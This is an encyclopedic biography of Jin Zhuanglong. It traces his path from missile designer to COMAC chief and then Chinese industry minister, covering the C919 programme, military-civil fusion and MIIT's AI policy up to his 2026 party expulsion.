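# Jin Zhuanglong: aerospace engineer and former Chinese industry minister

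## Who is Jin Zhuanglong, and how did he rise through China's space industry?

Jin Zhuanglong (金壮龙, born March 1964) is a Chinese aerospace engineer and former minister. He trained as a missile designer, rose through the state space industry in Shanghai and Beijing, and ran the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), the state company that builds the C919, a single-aisle airliner that competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. From July 2022 he led the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees manufacturing and telecommunications and shapes much of China's industrial policy for artificial intelligence. He lost his posts at the ministry in 2025. On 29 October 2026 the Central Committee, the Communist Party's elected leadership body of about 200 full members, confirmed his expulsion from the party, as Sina Tech reported in *工信部原党组书记、部长金壮龙被开除党籍处分*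 (2026).

| Date | Post or event |
|---|---|
| June 1989 | Joins the Eighth Design Department of the Shanghai Aerospace Bureau |
| May 1993 | Deputy director of the department |
| February 1996 | Director of the department |
| January 1998 | Director of the Shanghai Aerospace Bureau |
| June 1999 | Moves to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) |
| December 2001 | Deputy general manager of CASC |
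| June 2004 | Secretary-general of the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND); also deputy director of the China National Space Administration |
| July 2005 | Deputy director of COSTIND |
| March 2008 | General manager of COMAC |
| January 2012 | Chairman and party secretary of COMAC |
| 2017 | Executive deputy director of the party's military-civil fusion office |
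| July 2022 | Takes over MIIT, where he holds the posts of party secretary and minister |
| 28 February 2025 | Loses the party post at MIIT |
| 30 April 2025 | Loses the ministership |
| 29 October 2026 | The Central Committee confirms his expulsion from the party |

When Jin took over the ministry, the state broadcaster CGTN published a career summary, *China names commander-in-chief of C919 project as new MIIT head*, which supports most of the main steps from 1998 to 2017. China Vitae, an online database of Chinese officials, lists his 1996 and 2005 posts by year. The months given for 1993 to 1998 and for 2004 to 2012 come from unofficial biographies and are less reliable than the years.

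CGTN and China Vitae give Jin's birth year as 1964. Caixin's *China Names New MIIT Head After Corruption Probe of Predecessor* (2022) gave his age as 62 in July 2022, which would put his birth around 1960, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Ding and Tang's *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China* (2024) lists him as 53 at the October 2017 party congress and 58 at the October 2022 one, which fits a birth in March 1964. He also started university in 1982, when he would have been 18 if born in 1964, but about 22 if Caixin were right.

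### Party posts and state posts

A Chinese ministry or large state company has official posts, such as minister, chairman or general manager, alongside a party leadership group. The party secretary who heads this group is usually the most powerful official in the organisation. The same person often holds both kinds of post. The heading of CSIS's *Constructing a Modern Industrial System Centered on Advanced Manufacturing* (2024), the Washington think tank's translation of a January 2024 interview, lists Jin as "Party Group Secretary and Minister", in that order.

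The posts of party secretary and minister are separate appointments, and an official can gain or lose them at different times. In July 2022, Caixin reported Jin's appointment as party secretary. In 2025 he lost the party post two months before the ministership. The party post is generally the better guide to when an official gained or lost power.

The party also controls senior appointments. Officials of vice-ministerial rank and above are "central management cadres", as Ding and Tang explain, and the party's Central Organization Department, in effect its personnel office, controls their transfers and promotions. State companies come under the same system. When the aircraft and defence group AVIC changed its president in March 2022, it attributed the decision to the central committee, according to Smart Aviation APAC's *China's AVIC appoints new head* (2022).

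The head of a large state company is a party official on a posting, and the next posting may well be in government. Jin's predecessor at MIIT, Xiao Yaqing, moved from the Aluminum Corporation of China to the cabinet's secretariat, then to the regulator of state-owned companies, the market regulator and finally MIIT, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Xiao Yaqing*. Caixin's *China Names Aerospace Veteran Party Chief of State-Assets Regulator* (2026) covers a more recent transfer, that of AVIC's chairman, Cheng Fubo, to the top party post at the agency that supervises China's central state companies. Officials also move from government to state companies. Chen Mingbo, now both chairman and party secretary of CASC, had been a vice mayor of Chongqing, according to The Wire China. Jin's moves between company, commission and ministry were ordinary for someone of his rank, though they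 look unusual from outside China.

### Training

Jin studied from 1982 to 1986 at what is now Beihang University in Beijing. Beihang is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities oriented towards the defence industry. State defence companies have recruitment agreements with these universities or help to fund them, and graduates of the seven enter the industry more often than graduates of other universities.

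His degree was in winged missile design. A winged missile stays in the atmosphere, gets lift from its wings or body, and steers with movable surfaces, much as an aircraft does. Cruise missiles and anti-ship missiles are familiar examples, and the term can also include air-defence and air-to-air missiles. A ballistic missile's rocket, by contrast, burns for the first few minutes, and the warhead then coasts along a path that gravity largely determines. A designer must size a winged missile's wings and fins so that it can turn hard enough to reach its target while remaining controllable. Drag and weight must stay low enough for the engine to deliver the required range, and the guidance equipment, fuel and warhead must all fit in a narrow body. Much of this work is closer to designing an aircraft than a space launcher.

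He joined the Communist Party early, in May 1984, as a second-year undergraduate. The party is cautious about recruiting undergraduates, according to Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders*, a study of how defence engineers reached the top of Chinese politics. Schools of military engineering investigate applicants' political backgrounds before admitting them, and the defence industry checks recruits again, more intensively.

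Jin then took a master's degree in engineering at the Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology, finishing in 1989. The academy develops rockets and also trains postgraduates, so he was studying at his future employer. This may be why Ding and Tang date his aerospace career from 1987, two years before his first listed job. He earned his third degree, a doctorate in industrial economics (the study of how firms and markets in an industry are organised), from Fudan University in Shanghai in 2003, when he was already one of CASC's deputy general managers.

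### The Shanghai Aerospace Bureau

The Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology, formerly called the Shanghai Aerospace Bureau, dates from 1961 and now employs more than 16,800 people. Jin joined its Eighth Design Department as a technician in June 1989. He rose through the engineering grades, leading a team and then helping to run a research office, before becoming the department's deputy director in 1993 and its director in 1996.

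China Vitae's *Jin Zhuanglong* gives a different account of these years. It lists him as deputy director of a Shanghai electrical and mechanical engineering research institute from 1989 and its director from 1993, and in the Eighth Design Department only from 1996. The accounts may partly differ because they use different names for the same institution, since Chinese defence establishments have often had both a code number and a public title. The ranks are harder to reconcile. A deputy directorship at 25, in the year he finished his master's degree, is difficult to believe, and the slower climb from technician is more plausible. The entry's notes cite People's Daily Online as the source and date the last update of the career data to January 2010.

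CGTN, China Vitae, and Ding and Tang do not name any missile or rocket that Jin personally worked on. Judging by his degree and his first department, he probably worked on missiles. CGTN credits him with two second prizes in the state awards for scientific and technological progress, and with a special government allowance in 2001, but does not name the projects behind them.

The bureau designed and built the Feng Bao 1, an early Chinese launcher, and later the Long March 2D and the whole Long March 4 series. CGTN cites one achievement from Jin's time as director, the 1999 launch of the weather satellite FY-1C on a Long March 4B, and credits it to the bureau rather than to him. The launch, on 10 May, was the rocket's first flight and came sixteen months after he took over the bureau and a month before he moved to CASC. The 4B is a three-stage rocket, 44 metres tall, that can put about 2.8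 tonnes into the near-polar orbits that weather satellites use. It has since failed only once in 59 launches. Engineers began work on the Long March 4 concept in 1978, when Jin was 14. The chief designer was Sun Jingliang, and the first version flew in 1988. Jin can be credited with managing the bureau when the 4B first flew, but there is no evidence that he designed the rocket.

### CASC and the defence-industry commission

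CASC, the state group that owns the Shanghai academy, produces the Long March rockets and the crewed Shenzhou spacecraft. It divides the work among large academies. The Shanghai academy makes launchers, and another, the China Academy of Space Technology, launched the country's first satellite in 1970. A third makes solid-fuel motors and has developed long-range ballistic missiles, including the land-based DF-31 and the submarine-launched JL-2. CASC therefore works on both civil space and strategic weapons. Jin became one of its deputy general managers in December 2001, but it is unknown which parts of the business he supervised.

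CGTN reports that Jin moved to CASC in June 1999, while China Vitae lists him as head of the Shanghai bureau until 2001. Both could be right if he kept running the bureau after joining its parent group, but neither source reports that he did.

In June 2004 Jin moved from the industry to its regulator, COSTIND. Beijing had set up the agency in 1982 to manage the reform of the defence industry, as the old machine-building ministries, which owned the factories and laboratories in their sectors, were becoming corporations. COSTIND was separate from China's defence ministry and answered to both the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. It also oversaw the organisation of a whole industry, including Jin's former employer. This made it only loosely similar to DARPA, the US Department of Defense's agency for emerging technology, although Asia Society notes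 that people often compared the two.

He started as secretary-general and became a deputy director in July 2005, when he also joined the leadership of a preparatory group for a large passenger aircraft. China Vitae also lists him as a member of the commission's party group from 2004. It lists these posts under SASTIND, a successor agency that did not exist until 2008.

Alongside the COSTIND job, Jin was a deputy director of the China National Space Administration, until 2005 according to China Vitae. CASC, rather than the administration, builds China's rockets. The administration's head represents the Chinese space industry abroad and deals with other countries' space agencies, according to The Wire China's *Who's Who in China's Space Industry* (2026), and also holds posts at MIIT and SASTIND. Two decades earlier, Jin likewise combined a space-agency title with a job at the defence-industry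 regulator.

The government dissolved COSTIND in 2008 and passed its work to SASTIND and a new ministry, MIIT. Jin, who had helped run COSTIND, took over MIIT in 2022.

### Why the party promoted space engineers

Jin joined the Central Committee in 2007 as an alternate, a member who attends meetings but cannot vote, and was an alternate again from 2012. He became a full member in October 2017 and remained one in 2022 in the twentieth Central Committee, which later confirmed his expulsion.

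His promotion in 2017 was part of a wider movement of defence-industry figures into politics. The South China Morning Post reported in *China's technocrats blast off* that he and Yuan Jiajun, a former commander of the Shenzhou programme, had joined at least seven others with defence-industry backgrounds on the 204-member committee. Six of the nine had worked at CASC. Ding and Tang count 17 members with such backgrounds in that committee and 15 in the next, but they also include people from electronics and weapons manufacturing.

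People in the field tend to attribute the group's rise to competence. Xu Shijie, a missile scientist at Beihang who had briefly worked with some of them, told the newspaper that they had proved able to manage large and difficult projects. According to the Asia Society study, earlier generations of Chinese "technocrats" had engineering degrees but lost years to Mao's political campaigns, and their technical knowledge was out of date by the time they reached office. The defence engineers had practised their profession and then run enormous companies. In 2021, eight of the ten largest defence groups were among the world's 500 biggest firms. The engineers had also passed repeated political vetting, which mattered even more because the party ranks loyalty above skill.

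Other explanations focus on Xi Jinping, the party leader since 2012. Ni Lexiong, a Shanghai commentator, saw the promotions as a sign of how much Xi valued the defence industries. The political observer Zhang Lifan thought the engineers suited Xi because they had few ties to the party's older factions and might care less about power struggles. In his view, this made them convenient replacements for officials who had fallen in the anti-corruption campaign.

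Zhang's argument has held up less well than Xu's. By 2024 Ding and Tang saw the same people as a possible faction of their own. The engineers had attended the same few universities, their industry was largely closed to outsiders, and many had worked for one another. Ding and Tang stopped short of calling the group a faction because none of its members had reached the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. They suggest that Zhang Qingwei, an aerospace engineer who later governed several provinces, may be at the centre of the network, and they list Jin among his former deputies. Zhang Qingwei was COSTIND's last minister while Jin was a deputy director there, and then COMAC's chairman while Jin was its general manager. When Beijing sent Zhang Qingwei to govern Hebei province, Jin succeeded him as chairman (Aviation Week, *COMAC chairman resigns to take Hebei governorship*).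 This is good evidence that the two had a long working relationship, but any claim that Zhang Qingwei used his influence on Jin's behalf would be a guess.

These are outside interpretations of a group, and none establishes why the party picked Jin in particular. Jin was atypical in that he never held a provincial post; his promotions kept him in industry and in the central bodies that direct it. Five of the other engineers in the 2017 report were running provinces at the time, and Yuan and another CASC veteran, Ma Xingrui, rose through provincial office to the Politburo in 2022.

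## What did he do at COMAC and in the military-civil fusion office?

Jin began working on airliners while still at COSTIND, as deputy leader of the preparatory group for a large passenger aircraft. Unofficial biographies mention this role alongside his July 2005 promotion without giving it a separate date. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the project only in February 2007, and CGTN dates his leadership of the C919 from that year, so he more likely started in 2007. Little is known about his part in the group's work, which led to the founding of COMAC in 2008.

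China formed two groups for the national project in 2008, one in Shanghai to develop a large commercial aircraft and one in Xi'an to develop a military one, according to *大飞机工程的战略意义、实施瓶颈及改革建议* by Hu Siyuan (2010) of China's National Defence University. The split addressed a complaint made years earlier by Zhu Rongji, then premier. He told a meeting on civil aircraft in February 2000 that the biggest lesson of earlier attempts was not to use the methods of the planned economy and of military aircraft, according to Science and Technology Daily (2015).

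### COMAC's founding and method

COMAC opened on 11 May 2008 with registered capital of 19 billion yuan, then about $2.7 billion. Xin (2008) reported in *Homemade jumbo jet set to take off* that SASAC, the agency that supervises the central state companies, held 31.58% and a Shanghai state investor held 26.32%. Another 26.32% belonged to AVIC I and AVIC II, the state groups that built China's military aircraft and soon merged into AVIC, so COMAC was never completely separate from military work.

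At the opening ceremony, Jin, the new general manager, declined to give a timetable for building a large aircraft, saying nobody could do it in a day or two. He also said the company "poses no threat to jet-makers like Boeing and Airbus". His goals for the first few years were to deliver the ARJ21, a regional jet already in development, get the company running and train staff. Three years later, after COMAC showed a mock-up of the C919's forward fuselage at the Paris Air Show, Jin (2011) still played down the rivalry, writing in *Comac gaining ground on aircraft* that "this does not mark a potential competition with other major players". But the C919 would have to compete with Airbus and Boeing for orders.

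CGTN describes Jin as the C919's "commander-in-chief". Large Chinese state engineering programmes often have two heads, a practice that comes from missile and space work. The commander-in-chief is responsible for the schedule, money and staff, and for coordinating the organisations involved. The chief designer decides technical matters, such as the shape of the wing, what each system must do and whether to accept a design change. Wu Guanghui, the C919's chief designer, was also one of COMAC's deputy general managers, according to Beijing Review (2009), and so worked under Jin. In 2009 Wu said that 47 institutions from China and abroad were taking part, SHINE reported, and it was Jin's job to coordinate them.

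CGTN also credits Jin with leading the whole process from approval to first flight, which omits Zhang Qingwei, his predecessor as chairman. Zhang led COMAC when it chose the engine, and GE Aerospace quoted Zhang, not Jin, when it announced the deal.

COMAC used what SASAC's *Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, Ltd* (2016) calls an "airframer-suppliers" model. The company designs, assembles and sells the aircraft, takes it through certification and supports the airlines that fly it. Other firms develop most of the aircraft's systems. COMAC tells each supplier what its system must do and defines its interfaces with the rest of the aircraft. It must then make all the systems work together and prove to the regulator that the whole aircraft is safe. Boeing and Airbus work in broadly the same way.

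AVIC's factories made the C919's structure, and COMAC went largely to Western companies for its systems. The ARJ21 had used off-the-shelf Western components, but the C919's foreign suppliers had to form joint ventures with Chinese firms so that the domestic industry could learn from them, according to FlightGlobal. A joint venture between GE and AVIC was chosen to supply the avionics, the aircraft's electronic systems (IndustryWeek's *GE, Eaton Chosen as Suppliers for China Jumbo Jet Maker*). Rockwell Collins and a Chinese electronics company took on communications and navigation, and Honeywell worked with Hunan Boyun on the wheels and brakes (CAPA's *COMAC selects key suppliers for C919* (2010)). The engine, the LEAP-1C, came from CFM International, which GE and France's Safran jointly own. Another GE and Safran venture supplied the engine's housing and thrust reverser.

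Jin had defended buying abroad from the beginning. "We welcome foreign suppliers, and will purchase engines and other on-board systems," he told Xin (2008), in *New firm welcomes foreign collaboration*, adding that both sides would benefit. At the 2011 Paris Air Show he said "self-dependent innovation" and international cooperation would together get Chinese airliners into the air (Xinhua's *Comac president talks about self-dependent innovation* (2011)). Wu was more explicit, saying COMAC would use foreign engines at first while China developed its own.

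### The C919's timetable

FlightGlobal reported that Wang Wenbin, a COMAC assistant general manager, confirmed the C919's schedule to an industry congress in 2009. The plane was to fly in 2014 and enter service in 2016, after Chinese certification, but the company missed both dates.

| Milestone | 2009 plan | Later targets | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | 2014 | Mid-2015, then end of 2015, then 2016 | 5 May 2017 |
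| Chinese type certificate (approval of the design) | 2016 | 2021 | September 2022 |
| First delivery | 2016 | 2018 | 9 December 2022 |
| First commercial flight | 2016 | None given | 28 May 2023 |

The first flight came about three years late, while Jin was still at the company, and the first delivery came about six years late, after he had left.

*Comac Pushes C919 Delivery Date Back Again* (Perrett, 2013) is the best contemporary account of what caused the delays, and it draws on industry executives and officials close to the programme. COMAC had chosen its suppliers late and was then very slow to sign contracts with them. It was also slow to define the interfaces they needed to finish their own designs. Some suppliers had underestimated how long it would take to set up the required joint ventures with AVIC, which were meant to teach the domestic industry, and this delayed the systems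 those ventures were to make.

Basic design questions also stayed open for years. COMAC declared the preliminary design review complete in December 2011 with important issues unresolved. In the first half of 2013 it changed the centre wingbox, which joins the wings to the fuselage, from composite material to aluminium, and it still had not chosen a material for the fuselage. Managers tended to pass decisions up to their superiors, and teams working on different systems did not talk to each other enough. In 2012, Jin's first year as chairman, COMAC responded by appointing managers responsible for several systems at once.

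Perrett credited Jin with being realistic about the schedule. An industry executive quoted him as saying, "The goal is not to fly an aircraft that is not certifiable." The remark is second-hand, but the reasoning is sound. An early first flight would have looked good but achieved little if the prototype differed too much from the aircraft that airlines would receive, because the regulator could not have relied on its test flights and the manufacturer would have had to repeat them.

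The company was less candid in public. When it announced that the first flight would be in late 2015 and deliveries would start in 2018, its chief financial officer, Tian Min, denied any delay and said the plan had always been to fly 90 months after the 2008 launch (SHINE's *C919 set for debut flight in 2015, gets 400 orders*). Ninety months does lead to late 2015, but Wang had publicly said 2014. At the roll-out of the first aircraft in November 2015, Jin moved the flight to 2016 and would not say when that year, according to AIN (2015). COMAC officials said anonymously that they were still far from having a complete aircraft ready to fly. COMAC missed the realistic schedule of 2013 by about sixteen months.

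### The ARJ21 and the wide-body

COMAC inherited the ARJ21 programme, which began in 2002, along with the Shanghai factory that built the aircraft. The ARJ21 first flew in November 2008, and Wang expected the first delivery in late 2010. Chengdu Airlines received the aircraft in November 2015, at a ceremony where Jin spoke (GE Aerospace). Certification alone took six years, according to an interview with the programme's head, Luo Ronghuai, in the World Economic Forum's *The future of China's first homegrown commercial jet* (2015).

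COMAC was supposed to learn on the ARJ21 and apply the lessons to the C919. But it launched the C919 when the ARJ21 was still years from certification, and the smaller jet's troubles drew key people away. Some Chinese industry executives told Perrett that the country should have started with a turboprop, then built a regional jet, before attempting something like the C919. Even so, the ARJ21, since renamed the C909, has found a market at home. By June 2026, 186 were in service, making up 70% of China's regional fleet, according to COMAC figures reported in *Domestically produced C909 plane marks 10-year commercial operations Sunday* (Tu, 2026).

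The third programme was a wide-body jet for intercontinental routes, which COMAC planned to build with Russia's United Aircraft Corporation (UAC). The two companies formed a joint venture in 2017, Jin's last year at COMAC. In September 2023 the aircraft, the C929, was still in preliminary design, according to Yicai. COMAC's chairman has since called it China's first "independently developed" intercontinental airliner, in a post reported in the South China Morning Post's *China rallies aviation brainpower to get widebody C929 off the ground*. COMAC still plans to use foreign suppliers, and in June 2025 it signed preliminary agreements for the C929 with Safran and the American company Crane (Zhu (2025), in *MoUs for C929 inked in Paris*).

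### Did the C919 succeed?

Before the C919, China had not developed a large commercial aircraft since the 1970s. China Daily presented the plane's 2022 type certificate as proof that the country could develop a world-class airliner on its own. Airlines had 43 C919s by the end of September 2026, and each made an average of 3.2 flights a day, against 3.7 for the A320 (Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026)). By mid-October they had carried more than 8.4 million passengers, according to Xinhua's *China's homegrown C919 jet carries over 8.4 mln passengers* (2026). The C919's first scheduled international service, from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar, began in August. The flight rate is the most informative of these figures, because airlines would struggle to use an unreliable aircraft nearly as often as an A320.

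Production is COMAC's weak point. Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026) reported that China's three big state airlines expected 33 C919s in 2026 and had received 12 by early December. COMAC delivered 16 in 2025, against an original target of 75. Orders passed 1,500 in the summer of 2026, according to Xinmin Weekly (2026), and COMAC announced firm orders for another 210 on 7 December. At the 2025 rate, COMAC would need about 90 years to deliver the first 1,500.

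Part of the shortfall comes from US export controls on the LEAP-1C. *C919 marks new cooperation stage with Western companies* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, had already answered the charge of dependence by presenting the aircraft as the start of a new era of cooperation with foreign firms. That answer is partly fair, because Airbus and Boeing buy engines from CFM too. But the US government can stop deliveries to COMAC, and China's own replacement engine has not yet removed that risk.

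CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* points out that replacing foreign systems with domestic parts might give China more control but make the aircraft harder to sell abroad, where airlines want proven systems and dependable support. Western regulators have not yet certified COMAC's aircraft, and its customers are mostly Chinese airlines and smaller carriers in Southeast Asia.

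Jin's share of the credit and blame is clearer for the first flight than for anything later. He ran the company through most of the delay and got the aircraft into the air. Cendrowski (2017) judged that day, in *China's Answer to Boeing and Airbus Takes Its First Flight*, that the flight showed both how far China had come and how far it remained from a competitive airliner. Certification, the production rate and the response to export controls fell to Jin's successors, although they inherited supplier choices he had helped make.

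### The military-civil fusion office

By September 2017 Jin had left COMAC, after nine years there, to become executive deputy director of the office of the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Committee. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, companies, people and infrastructure between its defence and civilian economies. For example, a private electronics firm might supply the army, or a missile institute might find civilian buyers for a new material. Jin's new job was to bring the two economies closer together, whereas China had founded COMAC partly to keep airliners apart from military aircraft.

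China had been pursuing military-civil fusion for nearly two decades, and by 2015 it had many separate bodies coordinating the work. In 2017 the party put a single committee, headed by Xi Jinping, in overall charge. Senior leaders meet in such committees from time to time to settle policy. The permanent office prepares their meetings and documents, coordinates the ministries, provinces and armed forces, and checks whether they carry out the leaders' decisions. Xi chaired the third meeting on 2 March 2018 and stressed the need to lower the barriers between the commercial economy and the defence industry, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies*.

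Jin was a deputy to the director of the committee's office, who in 2017 was the vice-premier Zhang Gaoli. "Executive" in his title meant that he handled the daily running of the office. The post carried the rank of minister, which made him a senior official but well below the committee's deputy heads, who came from the top of the party and included the premier, Li Keqiang. In October 2017 the South China Morning Post wrongly described Jin as "first deputy" to Xi on the committee, confusing the committee with its office.

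The public record of his five years in the military-civil fusion office is thin. CGTN's career summary gives only his title and the year he took the job. China Vitae's biography of him, revised in February 2018, still listed him as general manager of COMAC, a post he had left six years earlier. In July 2018 he signed an article on deepening military-civil fusion in the party journal *Qiushi*. The article shows that he promoted the policy in public, as his job required, but it is not enough to connect him with any particular programme, company or purchase.

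### What the policy achieves

The official case for the policy is partly economic. Wang (2018) argued in *Military-civilian integration a necessary step*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, that a freer flow of technology, talent, capital and facilities would make military innovation more efficient and help the wider economy. The US government has emphasised the military side. In a 2020 fact sheet, the State Department called the policy an aggressive national strategy to build the world's most technologically advanced military, partly by stealing foreign technology. In January 2021, the US Defense Department put COMAC on a list of companies it linked to the Chinese military.

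Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai disputed part of this account in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 brief for a Washington think tank. They argued that American officials often described what China hoped to achieve as if it had already happened. In their view, China needed the policy because state companies dominated its closed defence industry and private firms still struggled to enter it, so it was a mistake to assume that every Chinese company already worked for the army. Kania later discussed the brief in The China Project's *The myths and realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion program* (2023).

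Evidence from inside China supports this. Qi Haotian (2019), a Peking University scholar who strongly favours fusion, wrote in *总体国家安全能力的生产方式变革* that the policy had produced impressive results but had also met many delays and obstacles. He urged the country to overcome the division between its military and civilian systems quickly. As an advocate, he had little reason to invent such problems. He was writing two years after the committee's creation, while Jin was helping to run its office.

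The sceptics still consider the policy a concern. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a US congressional commission that it was an important part of Beijing's effort to overtake the United States, especially in newer fields such as space, robotics and artificial intelligence. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, a study by a US Marine Corps officer, goes further and concludes that it has already sped up the modernisation of China's armed forces. The policy's results are much less well documented than its aims, and this effect is difficult to isolate because China was also spending heavily on its established defence companies in the same years.

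Xi has since favoured a broader phrase, "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities", which he used at the party congress of October 2022 and again in March 2023, by which time Jin was at MIIT. Ding and Tang (2023) describe both uses in *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration* and treat the phrase as a renewed push for the same policy.

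## What did he do and say as industry minister, above all on AI?

Jin took over MIIT because his predecessor, Xiao Yaqing, came under investigation after two years running the ministry. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), the party's disciplinary body, and the National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption agency, put Xiao under investigation on 28 July 2022. The next day the ministry announced at a meeting that Jin was its new party secretary, Caixin reported. In December 2022 the party expelled Xiao, and the authorities demoted him from ministerial rank to a clerk's grade.

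Jin became minister five weeks after taking the party post. The standing committee of the National People's Congress appointed him on 2 September 2022, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2022). Some sources date his term as minister from July because they conflate the two posts. CGTN, for example, called him the "new MIIT head" on 29 July.

### MIIT's powers over AI

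CGTN lists AI among the sectors MIIT oversees, but several bodies share responsibility for it. MIIT's role is to build up the industry. It writes development plans, organises technical standards, licenses telecommunications companies and supports the makers of robots, chips and industrial software. It also sets targets for computing infrastructure, alongside the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency.

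The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has most of the power to restrict AI services. Before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to register it with the regulator and show that its output stays within the censorship rules. MIIT deals with robot makers that want national standards for their joints or sensors.

The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and in 2023 it led the drafting of rules on ethics reviews for research projects. In March 2023 the government moved several of that ministry's industrial duties to MIIT, including policy on high-tech industries and science parks, so Jin's ministry grew in his first year. His job was to promote AI, and the officials with the most responsibility for its risks worked outside his ministry.

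### New industrialisation

Jin's main task was "new industrialisation", the Chinese leadership's programme for upgrading manufacturing with digital technology, AI and home-grown supply chains. *New Industrialization*, an analysis for CSIS by the consultants Schaefer and Combs, explains that Jiang Zemin, then China's president, introduced the phrase at the 2002 party congress and that Xi Jinping revived it at the 2022 congress, with 2035 as the target date. At a press conference in March 2023, Jin called the programme "an urgent necessity for building up China's competitive advantages".

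The programme responds to two pressures. Vietnam, Mexico and India compete with China's cheaper manufacturers, while the United States and its allies restrict the technology that China needs to make more advanced goods. Schaefer and Combs describe the intended remedy as a cycle in which high-tech firms develop better materials, machines and software, ordinary factories adopt them to make goods faster and with fewer defects, and the factories' purchases pay for the next round of innovation. The cycle can easily stall if ordinary factories don't adopt the technology. In 2022 only half of small suppliers in key industries had got beyond a basic level of digitisation, and 9% had reached an advanced one.

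Jin set out his programme in an interview that the People's Daily published on 10 January 2024 and CSIS later translated. He began with China's strengths, saying it was the only country with factories in every category of the United Nations' industrial classification and accounted for about 30% of world manufacturing output. But he said its industry still had to go from being big to being strong.

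He then described four tasks:

- **Traditional industries.** Industries such as steel and light manufacturing made up more than 80% of the sector, and Jin wanted to re-equip them.
- **Industries where China leads.** These included shipbuilding, solar panels, electric vehicles and batteries. He wanted to extend the lead while discouraging overcapacity.
- **New industries.** He named commercial space, biomanufacturing, humanoid robots and quantum technology, among others.
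- **AI in industry.** AI was to "empower new industrialization".

Jin called AI a strategic technology that was leading a new industrial revolution, and he treated it mainly as a tool for factories. He wanted more computing power, better algorithms, models and data, and more factories running on 5G networks. He also promised to help small companies that did not want to digitise, did not dare to, or did not know how.

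The Chinese text has a sentence on large models, the technology behind chatbots, that is missing from the English translation. In it, one of his few specific remarks on the technology, Jin said that one focus for these models was their use in production, and he called for both general-purpose models and specialised ones for particular industries. A specialised model might learn to predict furnace faults from a steel mill's records.

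Some evidence supports the approach. Xin Guobin, one of Jin's vice-ministers, said in July 2024 that demonstration factories for large aircraft, electric vehicles and high-speed trains had cut product development time by about 30% and raised productivity by about the same amount, according to a transcript in the trade newspaper China Electronics News. But these were the ministry's model factories, so the figures are a poor guide to what a small supplier could expect.

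China's success in batteries is also an ambiguous precedent. Schaefer and Combs trace it to decades of gradual upgrading that began with mining, and find that targeted government strategy arrived only in the 2010s. That is a good argument for modernising old industries but a weaker one for officials choosing the next ones. When local governments all back the same sector, they can also create overcapacity, as in the car industry. In 2020, 101 of China's 122 carmakers were using less than 60% of their capacity.

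Jin was fairly open about China's weaknesses. In a signed essay, *Fully Implement the Spirit of the 20th Party Congress*, he named dependence on foreign core technologies, unstable supplies of key products and many inefficient companies, and argued that American restrictions would make these problems harder to fix. In July 2024 he told reporters that there were "still outstanding shortcomings in key core technologies", according to the South China Morning Post's *China seeks to hop tech hurdles with robots, 6G* (2024).

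### Robots, 6G and foreign companies

Jin had talked about more distant technologies since the start of his term. In March 2023 he promised action plans for 6G, humanoid robots, the metaverse and quantum technology, and listed AI among the emerging industries the ministry would cultivate, as reported in China Daily's *R&D of 6G, other future tech to get high priority* (2023). In January 2024 MIIT and six other bodies issued a guideline on such "future industries". The guideline called for breakthroughs in about 100 core technologies by 2025.

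He gave more detail at a press conference on 5 July 2024, which China Daily's *Firms to get support for future tech, products* (2024) covers. The ministry would run research projects, develop "landmark products" and set up incubators. His list included:

- humanoid robots, which have roughly human form so that they can work in places built for people;
- 6G, the mobile network standard due to follow 5G around 2030;
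- atomic-level manufacturing, which means shaping materials with a precision of single atoms, for instance in advanced chips;
- brain-computer interfaces, which turn signals from the brain into commands for a machine.

State funds for chips, manufacturing and small firms were meant to attract private money. The ministry would also support certain regions in finding uses for humanoid robots, according to China Daily (2025). This was sensible while the robots still had few paying customers, because their makers need real workplaces to find out what the machines can do.

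Jin also discussed electric and connected vehicles with Tesla's Elon Musk in May 2023, and met Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, in Beijing on 23 October 2024. He told Cook he hoped Apple would invest more in innovation and "grow alongside Chinese firms", according to RTHK's *Nation's industry chief meets Apple boss in Beijing* (2024). They also discussed data security and cloud services, and Jin said China was opening its telecommunications sector further, as Xinhua's *China's minister of industry and information technology meets Apple CEO Tim Cook* (2024) reported.

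Zhu, writing for the Shanghai news site SHINE, linked the meeting to Apple Intelligence, the AI service Apple was then planning to bring to China. This is Zhu's interpretation, and there is no record of Jin discussing the service with Cook. It is plausible, though, because an AI service may send users' requests to remote servers, and Beijing regulates where such data goes.

China.Table's *Jin Zhuanglong – open-minded space expert* (2024) contrasted his international manner abroad with his calls at home for more independent supply chains. Both fit China's policy, which was to have foreign firms invest and train local suppliers while also becoming able to manage without them. Jin had followed the same policy at COMAC.

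### What the ministry issued

MIIT issued or co-signed several important AI documents while Jin was minister. They are evidence of the ministry's policy, but it is unknown how much of them he shaped.

The most restrictive rules were the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. MIIT was one of seven bodies that issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration. Providers that offer generative AI to the public must use lawfully obtained training data, label some generated content and keep output within the censorship rules. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, which excludes much of the factory use that Jin was promoting.

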